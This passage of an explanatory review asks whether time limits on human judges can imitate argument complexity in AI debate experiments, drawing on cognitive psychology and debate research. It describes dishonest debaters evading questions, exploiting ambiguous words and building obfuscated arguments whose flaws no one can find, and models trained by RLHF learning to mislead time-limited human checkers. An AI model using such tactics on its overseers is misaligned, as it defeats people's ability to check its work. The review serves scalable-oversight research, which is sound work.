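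The biggest problem with grading arguments by the time judges need is that it can hide how many judges would fail however long they had. METR averages the times of successful attempts only. If nine experts fail at a task and a tenth finishes it in an hour, the average is one hour, the same as for a task that all ten finish in an hour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. Researchers grading arguments for a debate experiment would do better to record, for each argument, both how long unhurried judges took when they got it right and how many got it wrong even though they could have taken longer.

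## Does judgment under short limits predict judgment on harder arguments?

A person's quick verdict on a question predicts fairly well the verdict they will give with more time, mainly because people seldom change their minds. It predicts much less well how they will do on a harder question. In several experiments, making a task more complex lowered the accuracy people could reach, no matter how much time they had.

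Using a short time limit to imitate a complex argument relies on predictions about harder questions, and the evidence for those predictions is weaker. Most of that evidence also comes from tasks that take seconds and involve no opponent.

### The same question with more time

A student who has watched thirty seconds of a lecture can guess how useful it will be, but might think differently after five hours of checking its facts. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) studied whether quick judgments could help predict slow ones. If so, developers could train AI systems to imitate careful human judgment without paying for many hours of it. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares this with the early stages of *distillation*, in which developers train a fast AI system to predict the judgments of people who get more and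 more help.

The researchers gave volunteers two tasks. One was to make rough estimates without looking anything up, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. The other was to decide whether a politician's statement was true, using a search engine. For each estimation question, volunteers gave a probability after 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, and then another three minutes. For the political statements, these periods were 30 seconds, 90 seconds and six minutes. Volunteers made 18,577 judgments on estimation questions and 7,974 on political statements.

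Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had hoped. They considered this a serious flaw in the dataset and recommended that future projects choose tasks that need more thought and research.

They also trained algorithms to predict the slow judgments. On the estimates, always predicting 50% gave an average squared error of 0.138. The best algorithm reduced this to 0.098 with all the slow judgments in the training data. With 97% of those hidden, leaving mostly quick judgments, the best algorithm reached 0.112, about two-thirds of the improvement. The algorithms usually didn't have the same person's quick answer to the question they were predicting, so this is mainly evidence that some people's quick answers help predict other people's slow ones.

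An earlier pilot used paid workers and a wider range of time limits. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk about the pilot, Evans gives the workers' accuracy under the shortest and longest limits.

| Task | Shortest limit | Accuracy | Longest limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 5 seconds | 59% | 320 seconds | 79% |
| Political statements | 20 seconds | 56% | 540 seconds | 65% |

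The two tasks seem about equally hard under the shortest time limits, but their scores differ by 14 points under the longest. A researcher who had only the scores from the shortest limits could not have known which task people would improve on more with extra time. On the political statements, even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. They may have reached the highest accuracy they could, but most people used much less than the time available, so some may have stopped trying.

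Confidence also grew faster than accuracy on the political statements. With more time, participants were right more often, but their squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, tended to get worse. Someone who gives a false statement a 60% chance of being true scores 0.36, and someone who gives it 90% scores 0.81.

Few participants switched sides. On the political statements, 12% moved from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the last. These figures exclude the many others who started at exactly 50% and then picked a side.

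### Why people keep their first answer

Psychologists have studied changes of mind with a simpler method, the *two-response* experiment. A participant gives the first answer that comes to mind, sees the problem again, and takes as long as she likes to give a final answer. In experiments by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, people spent little time reconsidering and hardly ever changed their answer.

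In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) pointed out that some of those people may have ignored the instruction to answer quickly. In two of their four experiments, they set a deadline of three seconds, roughly how long people need just to read the question and click. In two, they also made participants memorise a pattern of dots, to leave them less capacity for reasoning.

One kind of problem describes a group of 995 I.T. technicians and five boxers. Someone picks a member at random, and the only clue is that this person is strong. The accepted answer is "technician", because strength would have to be about 200 times as common among boxers to outweigh the numbers, but most people are tempted to say "boxer". The other kind asks whether a conclusion follows logically, using conclusions that sound true but don't follow or sound false but do. The table shows how often people were right before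 and after thinking the problem over, averaged across the four experiments.

| First answer, then final answer | Group problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The final answer matched the first 87% of the time on the group problems and 90% of the time on the logic problems. If the two had been unrelated, they would have matched about 50% of the time. Reconsidering raised accuracy from 33% to 40% on the group problems and from 46% to 48% on the logic problems.

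The same experiments included versions without the trap. When the group had 995 boxers and five technicians, the stereotype and the numbers supported the same answer, and final accuracy was 94%. These problems have the same length and number of steps as the ones with the trap. The misleading stereotype therefore lowered accuracy by 54 points, even though people had no time limit on their final answer, while hurrying lowered it by seven. Hurrying people through the easier version would not have reproduced the difficulty of the harder one, which came from a tempting wrong answer.

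People might stick with a wrong answer only because they have already committed to it. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* tests this by comparing people who answered only once with two-response groups of about 200 people each, who gave a hurried answer and then a final one. The hurried answers contained more errors than the single answers. In the standard version of the experiment, the final answers were about as good as the single answers, but in a modified version they were still worse. Commitment can therefore matter, but it doesn't seem to explain the standard result.

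Another possibility is that people misread the problem at the start and then reason about the wrong question. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* lists this among the criticisms of two-response research. If this criticism is right, a few more minutes would help a judge only if she used them to reread the question.

Repeating a problem doesn't help most people either. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave participants a series of puzzles like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants' first and considered answers mostly stayed wrong throughout the series. The few who corrected themselves then got the following puzzles right on their first answer. They had been missing an idea, and once they had it they no longer needed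 the extra time.

Time pressure also doesn't make able reasoners perform like less able ones. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting the first answer right, but at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. Able reasoners did better mostly because they started with better intuitions, and they kept that advantage under time pressure. This is a problem for an experimenter who wants a hurried expert to stand in for an unhurried novice, because the expert may keep most of her expertise.

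Quick and slow answers are strongly linked, partly because people given unlimited time on these problems made little use of it. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, a review of this literature, likewise reports that time pressure and a memory load make careful, analytical answers only slightly less common. A judge whose first impression is wrong for a systematic reason will often still be wrong with more time.

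### When the task itself gets harder

Sometimes greater complexity only makes a task take longer. *Environmental influences on neural systems of relational complexity* describes a self-paced visual task with three levels of complexity. In one condition, average times rose from 3.1 to 4.0 to 5.0 seconds as the task got more complex. Accuracy averaged about 96% and didn't differ significantly between conditions. If the same were true of arguments, a shorter time limit would be a reasonable substitute for a harder argument.

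Even then, the relationship between time and complexity may differ from person to person. In *Time-accuracy functions for determining process and person differences*, Kliegl, Mayr and Krampe measured over 17 sessions how long 20 young and 20 old adults needed to see a problem to reach 75%, 87.5% and 100% accuracy. The old adults were slower, and converting young adults' times into old adults' times took different multipliers for simple and complex tasks. An adjustment that correctly predicts how a slower judge will do on easy arguments could therefore be wrong for hard ones.

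When a task requires people to hold more in mind, they often can't reach the same accuracy, even with more time. In *Beyond resources*, Oberauer and Kliegl (2001) had 16 young and 17 old adults keep several numbers in memory and update them. When people had more numbers to remember, they approached their best accuracy more slowly, and that best accuracy was lower.

Sentence-reading experiments are an even clearer case, because the accuracy ceiling moves while speed stays nearly the same. To understand "The editor that the book amused laughed", a reader has to connect "laughed" with "editor", several words earlier. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* reports that readers were less accurate the more words separated the subject from the verb, even at the ceiling of the curve. They were faster when the two were adjacent, but once anything separated them, adding more words didn't slow readers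 further. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* describes similar results from earlier studies of sentences and word lists.

Readers take more time over the longer sentence, and even when they have finished it, they get it wrong more often than the shorter one. Their performance on the shorter sentence, however much they were hurried, would not show how often they get the longer one wrong.

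The kind of complexity matters too. In *Sequential and coordinative complexity in time-accuracy functions for mental arithmetic* (Verhaeghen and colleagues, 1997), 18 younger and 16 older adults did sums of single-digit numbers. Some sums had ten operations instead of five. Others had brackets, which require people to store one result while working out another. The older adults did as well as the younger ones on sums of either length without brackets. With brackets, the older adults took longer to get started and levelled off at a lower accuracy, though they approached that level no more slowly than the younger adults approached theirs.

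Suppose an experimenter chose judges by testing them on the sums without brackets. She would conclude that the two age groups were equally good, and that a judge who can handle five steps needs only more time to handle ten. Both conclusions would mislead her about sums with brackets, and many arguments resemble those sums. Examples include proofs by cases and claims that hold only if an earlier assumption still does.

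Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, looked for the point at which people fail altogether. They showed graphs of statistical interactions to 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with such data. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a drug might work better in young patients than in old ones, and that difference might be larger in women than in men, and larger still among smokers. People have to consider every variable at once to understand the whole pattern, so the problem is hard to divide into parts.

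Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they performed at chance. Haste alone can't explain the errors, since participants also slowed down. The University of Queensland (2005) reports that their confidence fell too, so they apparently noticed that they were struggling.

The limit of about four fits other research on memory. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of young adults' central memory store at three to five meaningful items. What counts as one item depends on what a person knows. A chess player sees a familiar defence as one item, while a beginner sees six separate pieces. Similarly, the same argument can be within one judge's capacity and beyond another's.

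These results suggest, as a rough rule, that extra complexity mostly slows a judge down until she can no longer hold in memory everything she has to consider together. Beyond that point it makes her less accurate, and a longer limit won't restore her accuracy. Experiments with short limits on simple arguments only test judges below that point. A judge who scored 70% after a minute on a three-variable problem might score 90% after ten minutes, but she could still be at chance with five variables.

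Judges of real arguments can usually write things down and check one part at a time, which Halford's task made difficult. The rule therefore applies most directly to steps that nobody has managed to break up.

### Speeded tests and slow answers

People who design exams have long distinguished *speeded* tests from *power* tests. In a speeded test, such as a timed page of simple additions, nearly everyone could answer every question correctly, but there are too many to finish, so the score reflects how fast someone works. A power test gives candidates plenty of time, and the questions get harder until the candidate fails; a take-home mathematics exam is closer to this kind. Most exams mix the two.

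A debate experiment with a short limit and easy arguments is a speeded test that researchers would like to use in place of a power test. Researchers usually compare two tests by checking whether the people who do well on one also do well on the other. That comparison would help them choose judges, but it doesn't show whether a time limit can imitate complexity. If every judge scored exactly 30 points lower on complex arguments than on hurried simple ones, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but the hurried scores would still overstate how well each judge could oversee complex work.

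Tight limits may also penalise the most capable people. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* found that people with better overall scores took longer on puzzles that involved working out the missing piece of a pattern. The average was 15.9 seconds per puzzle. A ten-second limit would probably have interrupted the strongest participants more often than the weakest.

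The same analysis found that correct answers took longer relative to wrong ones as the puzzles got harder. *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* reports a similar change. Correct answers came faster than errors on the easier questions but slightly slower on the hardest ones. A slow response to an easy question suggests that the person doesn't know the answer, but on a hard question it may mean they are making progress.

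Participants in both studies chose how long to take, so these figures can't show whether extra time helps more on hard questions, or what effect a shorter or longer limit would have had. How fast a debate judge reaches a verdict means different things for easy and hard arguments, so her speed alone can't be used to estimate whether she is right.

### What changes when there is an opponent

In nearly all these experiments, nobody was trying to make the participant fail. Nobody watched for her mistakes and chose the sentences and sums accordingly, and nobody offered to help her find those mistakes.

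Problems with a trap are probably the closest to a debate, because a dishonest debater's job is to make a wrong answer feel right, as the stereotype of the strong boxer does. If debaters succeed, the two-response results suggest that the effect will persist under a longer time limit. Debaters would then make arguments harder without adding steps, so a complexity measure based on counting steps would not capture the added difficulty.

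But a debate has an honest side, and the participant facing the boxer problem had no one to point out that there were 199 technicians for every boxer. One sentence from an honest debater might help a judge more than an hour of thinking alone. It is encouraging that the people who solved one bat-and-ball puzzle then solved the rest immediately, although they found the idea themselves. Two-response experiments measure how far a judge gets without help, so they are more informative about the comparison group in a debate experiment than about the judges who see the debate.

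The political statements are also partly adversarial, since politicians want people to believe them. Extra time helped much less on these statements than on the estimates, where nobody had a motive to deceive. This is weak evidence that deception caused the difference, because the tasks also required different knowledge and the politicians couldn't respond to what the judge was thinking.

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) compares how long chess players spent on moves against real opponents with how good those moves were. Moves that took longer were worse on average, because players stop to think when the position is difficult. More complex positions led to worse moves, and this effect was larger when players took longer to move.

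The study also found that players with more time left on the clock made better moves than players with less, even when both spent the same time on the move. This matters for debate experiments because most of their judges stopped before their limit. Two judges who each take a minute may not judge equally well if one had a limit of 90 seconds and the other had ten minutes. However, the chess data come from ordinary games rather than an experiment, and chess opponents exploit errors but don't try to persuade anyone that those errors were good moves.

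The time scales also differ greatly, from three seconds of thought about a boxer to fifteen minutes with a transcript. A judge who can reread, take notes and look for contradictions can use time in ways that participants in most of these studies could not. Extra time is therefore more likely to help her, but that doesn't make her performance in one minute on an easy debate any more likely to predict her performance in fifteen on a hard one.

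### Does more time help people who rate AI systems?

*Cognitive Science* is a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In it, the institute asks whether giving raters more time to reflect would help or hurt alignment, given that they would then produce less training data. It also asks whether people can learn how much time each choice deserves. Citing work from 2023, the institute notes that the best policy is to decide both very easy and very hard choices quickly.

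That policy follows from the shape of the speed–accuracy curve. More time adds little accuracy to an easy judgment that is already near its ceiling, or to a hard one whose ceiling is barely above chance. It is difficult to tell early on which hard judgments are worth the effort. In the imaginary example with arguments A and B, judges were equally accurate on both after a minute, but a second minute added ten points on A and only two on B. The chess players tended to make worse moves when they deliberated longest, so even practised people may spend a lot of time on decisions where it does little good.

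Several quick judgments combined can be as accurate as one slower judgment. In the pilot study, people with five seconds judged 59% of the estimates correctly, and people with up to 320 seconds judged 79% correctly. If 21 people each spent five seconds on a question and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be correct about 80% of the time, for a total of 105 seconds of work. Assuming independence is optimistic, because many people share the same false beliefs.

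On a question with a trap, voting lowers accuracy. First answers to the group problems were right 33% of the time. A majority of 21 such people would be right about 5% of the time, again assuming their errors were independent. A majority of slow answers would also usually be wrong, because slow answers were right only 40% of the time. An AI developer would therefore have to know what kind of mistakes raters were making before choosing between many quick ratings and a few slow ones.

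Evans and his collaborators also tested this choice in the pilot. They fixed the total cost of the human judgments and varied the share spent on slow ones. According to the talk, models trained on those judgments did better when people had time for research and calculation than when nearly all the budget went on the quickest answers. This favours a mixture of fast and slow judgments, at least for questions with a right answer that people can find by working at it.

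When people rate AI systems, there is often no answer key, and more time may change the standard they apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that people who have to wait before deciding whether someone broke a rule keep closer to its literal wording. The proposed explanation is that waiting lets them suppress an immediate moral reaction. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in to reach an injured child. A rater who answers at once may say that the driver did nothing wrong, and one who waits may say that the driver broke the rule. These raters would be applying different standards, so the difference between their answers isn't simply one of accuracy, and an AI system would learn a different standard depending on whose ratings it was trained on.

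Surveys that ask people what they would pay have a similar problem. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews attempts to improve the answers by giving people time to think. People given extra time usually contradicted themselves less and named prices up to about 40% lower. But in one study of payments for better hygiene in Africa, researchers could compare the answers with what people did, and the group with extra time seems to have been further off. If the researchers had looked only at consistency, they would probably have counted the extra time as a success. Developers who judge raters by how well they agree with themselves or one another could make the same mistake.

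*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, a set of studies from 2025, found that people prefer deliberation to intuition on complex reasoning tasks. A rater may therefore become more confident in a verdict because she spent ten minutes on it, even if she would have given the same verdict after ten seconds. This is at least consistent with the results for the pilot participants whose confidence exceeded their accuracy on political statements.

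Researchers could study the institute's question with a two-response experiment on debates. *Reasoning about climate change* already uses this design with arguments instead of puzzles. Participants rate their agreement with an argument from 0 to 100 as soon as they see it, then again after thinking for as long as they like. A version for debate would need arguments at several levels of complexity whose correct verdicts are known, only some of which contain a planted trap. It would also need a group of judges who give only the slow answer, because a judge who commits to a verdict after thirty seconds may spend the next ten minutes defending it.

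## Does a larger argument always need more of the judge's time?

In theory, a judge needs little more time for a large argument than for a small one. If a debater can find the faulty step, the judge only has to check that step. When people tried this, the debaters often couldn't find the faulty step, and giving the judge more time then didn't help much.

### One step out of a million

Suppose Maria's restaurant bill has a thousand lines. The waiter says the total is right, and a friend at her table says it is wrong. The waiter writes down the running total after every line. The friend must then point to a line where the new total isn't the old total plus the price, and Maria checks that line with one addition. If the friend can't point to a faulty line, Maria pays the bill.

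In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call this method *cross-examination* and use it to work out how little a judge has to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The measure does not include how much the debaters write.

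In their version, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation. Each step combines two bits by a simple rule, such as "write 1 only if both are 1". Bob then names a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂(size) bits, and then reads Alice's result and the two inputs, which takes three more. So

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

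Each time the computation doubles in length, the maximum number of bits the judge reads rises by one. She reads at most 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰) and at most 33 for one of about a billion (2³⁰).

Debaters could also follow one path through the computation, as they did in the debate about Alaska and Bali. The judge then reads one turn for each level they pass through. This takes little time for a shallow computation, but if each of a million steps depends on the one before, the path can be a million turns long. Cross-examination avoids this by making Alice write out all million results.

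The method also works on the judging itself. Alice can write out how a judge would work through the entire debate, and Bob can point to one faulty step. The researchers use this to show that for any question a debate of manageable length can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic, since their formula guarantees only that the judge reads at most 43 bits if the computation takes a trillion steps (2⁴⁰), but that is still very little.

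The result depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the fault. Everyone knows in advance which steps the computation should contain, and each step is simple enough for the judge to check immediately. The unsolved problems the researchers list include debaters with limited computing power and questions that require human judgment.

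The number of bits a judge reads also doesn't determine how long the judge has to think. Of the 23 bits in the first example, 20 only tell the judge where to look, and a person can read a step number in a second or two. Understanding the step takes longer, but the theory counts it as three bits. Suppose the disputed line on Maria's bill applies the drinks voucher to a bottle that her table ordered at 6:55 and received at 7:10. The subtraction is easy, but she has to work out what the voucher means. If the step depended on an area of physics she had never studied, she might need months to understand it.

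### Ten minutes for a physics puzzle

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

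The debaters understood the physics, and the judges found it confusing. The team chose a high target because it wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, rather than a small one detectable only with statistics. A high target is also quicker to test.

The earliest debates were free-form, with turns of up to 350 characters. Online workers judged some of them and tended to rush. The team then found more capable judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Those judges had about forty times the 90 seconds that Parrish and colleagues later allowed, so haste is a poor explanation for this failure.

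The dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether an answer would still hold if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest side pretended not to understand what "varying density" meant and asked its own question instead. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. The dishonest side also often repeated its most persuasive point in slightly different words, so a judge with more time could end up just reading more repetition.

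The team therefore changed what the judge had to decide. In the new format, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches an agreed depth. The judge then decides only the last disagreement, and whoever wins it wins the entire debate.

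The researchers illustrate this with the claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether there are five primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two between 5 and 10. The judge just has to see that 7 is the only one, and can ignore the numbers from 11 to 20.

The dishonest debater could still exploit the ambiguity of "between". If it includes 5, there are two primes, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which claim has since come under attack. The copy has to choose one meaning of "between", and either choice exposes the mistake. They also call this cross-examination, although it differs from pointing to a faulty step. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it uses none of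 the judge's ten minutes unless a debater quotes it.

Because people can't be copied, the team suggested workarounds such as replaying the debate from an earlier round. It needed them because ambiguity kept causing problems in the physics debates. One dishonest debater argued that an iceberg's "displacement" increases when its trapped air escapes, so the water spills over. Displacement does increase if the word refers to the ice alone, but not if it refers to the ice and air together. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked, and explaining the trick took more words than the format allowed.

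The evidence that the new format helped is informal, because the team mostly tested it on themselves and changed the rules often. Smaller questions weren't always easier, either. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, shows an honest argument they had split into around 30 parts without finishing half of it. Where the splitting stopped, the widest disagreement between the two sides was about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

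### Flaws that neither debater can find

The follow-up's main finding was that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can locate. In these debates, a debater who couldn't show a flaw in the opponent's argument had to let it stand. Buhl and colleagues explain that the dishonest side can use this to force a draw.

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two water pipes squirts farther. She was confident that, ignoring friction, they squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer, using Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

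Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bakery made a profit last year. She picks a related question that neither debater can answer, such as whether sales in March were higher than in February. She then claims both that March sales were higher and that, if they were, the bakery made a profit.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If March sales were higher, the second claim is false, because the bakery made no profit. If they weren't, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition fails. Bob knows that the bakery lost money, but he has only an even chance of picking the false claim. Alice can then defend each claim with two more, built in the same way, and still only one of the four is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and a claim that Bob picks at random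 is true 99.9% of the time.

Cross-examination fails here because it relies on Bob to point to the flaw. If he can't, the judge can only check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and each step takes a minute to check. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in ten minutes and a 10% chance in 100 minutes.

Suppose also that half of the arguments she sees are sound, and that she accepts an argument unless she finds a mistake. She would be right 50.5% of the time after ten minutes, 55% after 100 minutes and 75% after more than eight hours. Her accuracy rises in proportion to the share of the argument she has checked, so her speed–accuracy curve is a straight line that reaches 100% only when she has checked every step, after nearly 17 hours. With a million steps, she would need almost two years of checking day and night. In a ten-minute experiment, her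 results would look as if she could not beat chance however long she had.

The judge also learns little from checks that find no flaw, because a sound argument of the same length looks almost identical. In both cases, one debater says that any flaw is very unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere. If the honest debater has a good reason to suspect the argument, that reason may be an intuition from years of solving physics problems, which is hard to explain to a judge.

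Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument of this kind only if random checking would expose an error in it, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

A reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could search the other's for mistakes. Barnes agreed that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned a similar idea into a formal method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The judge makes only a fixed number of judgments, however long the argument, but the debaters must spell out every step. For a large piece of software, the programmer would have to document how and why every part works.

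### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Later researchers tried to avoid writing everything out by changing what Bob has to do. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They continue with that sub-claim, and a human judge settles the last one. Alice also earns or loses points along the way, depending on whether Bob's figures are inconsistent in the direction she predicted.

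This removes Alice's reward for making an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose one of her ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that Bob's figure is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, she gains 0.1 points if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

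But Bob can also cast doubt on sound arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small chances of error in the sub-claims can't make the conclusion much more likely to be wrong. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

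For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show it works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. A proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps has ρ = 1,000. Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error. The method can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. The researchers suggest that AI systems could write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use debate for less exact claims.

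The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The researchers prove that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but their procedure for constructing him requires the true answers. In practice, training would have to produce him some other way. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected this.

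Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it. The judge would then need some way to tell whether the evidence is independent. In a reply, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes pointed out that the method excludes any argument in which errors can add up. But she also thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

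*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, favoring the ones that matter most, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a statistical method, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If the majority doesn't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If she claims only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can object to the 50-paper argument without checking any papers.

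Each further level of splitting divides Bob's chance by about four, so the debaters have to repeat the debate more times. The table shows how many repetitions give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim, if Alice splits every claim into 99 parts and the judge takes one minute to settle each debate.

| Levels of splitting | Parts at the bottom | Debates needed | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 11 | 11 minutes |
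| 2 | 9,801 | 47 | 47 minutes |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 | 3 hours 11 minutes |
| 4 | 96,059,601 | 766 | 12 hours 46 minutes |

The judge needs more time for a larger argument, but each extra level multiplies her time by about four and the argument's size by 99. The researchers also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people questions without using any knowledge of how they reach their answers.

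Unlike the 2025 method, this one gives Bob a winning strategy on every individual question, and he doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false. It still assumes that the human judgments at the bottom are right, that everyone agrees how the parts support the whole, and that Alice can find a way to split her claim that isn't too sensitive to errors.

Spot checks can work without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single AI system that has to convince a human checker. They were concerned that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them honest. Their main method works if errors in a small share of the human judgments would not change the result.

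If a result can be false only when at least 5% of the judgments are wrong, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error in a false result, whether the argument contains a thousand judgments or a million. If the result depends on every judgment, the checker has to repeat them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making results less fragile by rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer.

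### Time, size and the hardest step

The time a judge needs, the size of an argument and the difficulty of its hardest step are three separate quantities. In the invented cases below, the judge keeps checking until she has at least a 95% chance of finding a false step, and the time she spends locating steps on the page doesn't count.

| Argument | Can a debater find a false step? | Steps the judge checks | Judge's time |
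|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-minute steps, one false | Yes | 1 | 1 minute |
| 1,000,000 one-minute steps, one false | Yes | 1 | 1 minute |
| 1,000 one-minute steps, one false | No | 950 | Nearly 16 hours |
| 1,000 one-minute steps, 50 false | No | About 59 | About an hour |
| Ten steps, of which the false one takes eight hours to understand | Yes | 1 | 8 hours |

The smallest argument in the table takes the judge 480 times as long as the largest. Splitting the eight-hour step into smaller pieces might help, just as extra levels in an HCH tree make up for short shifts, but only if someone can understand each piece without understanding the rest.

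The effect of a ten-minute limit therefore depends on whether the debaters can find the flaw. If they can, the limit restricts how hard the disputed step can be, but the argument around it can be very large. If they can't, the limit restricts how much of the argument the judge can check, so giving the judge less time is similar to giving them a longer argument. Experimenters could find out which case applies by asking the honest debater, before the judge sees anything, to mark the step where the opponent's argument fails.

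## Does the same time limit give the same accuracy when AI systems learn to persuade the judge?

The same time limit can give very different accuracy. In two experiments from 2024, people had a fixed time to check an AI system's work, and their accuracy changed as researchers trained the system. Accuracy under a three-minute limit therefore depends on the system that produced the work as well as on what a judge can handle in three minutes.

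Something similar could happen to Maria. Suppose the restaurant, without intending to cheat anyone, tries several bill layouts each month and keeps the ones that customers query least. After a year, she may catch fewer mistakes in five minutes, even though her arithmetic is just as good and the bills haven't got longer.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check two kinds of work by language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The judge had three minutes with the argument and the story to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program. The judge had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on her own test cases.

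The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. The researchers had tried out 45 readers and 20 students and dropped the careless and least accurate ones. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers then trained the models to win approval. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so an automatic substitute judged the outputs during training. For the stories, they tried two substitutes. One predicted the verdicts of judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, and the other predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general. For the programs, they used a simple check whose verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59. The students' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, so the check predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict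 did.

Finally, people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the table, "false approvals" means the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right.

| Task and training signal | Time limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
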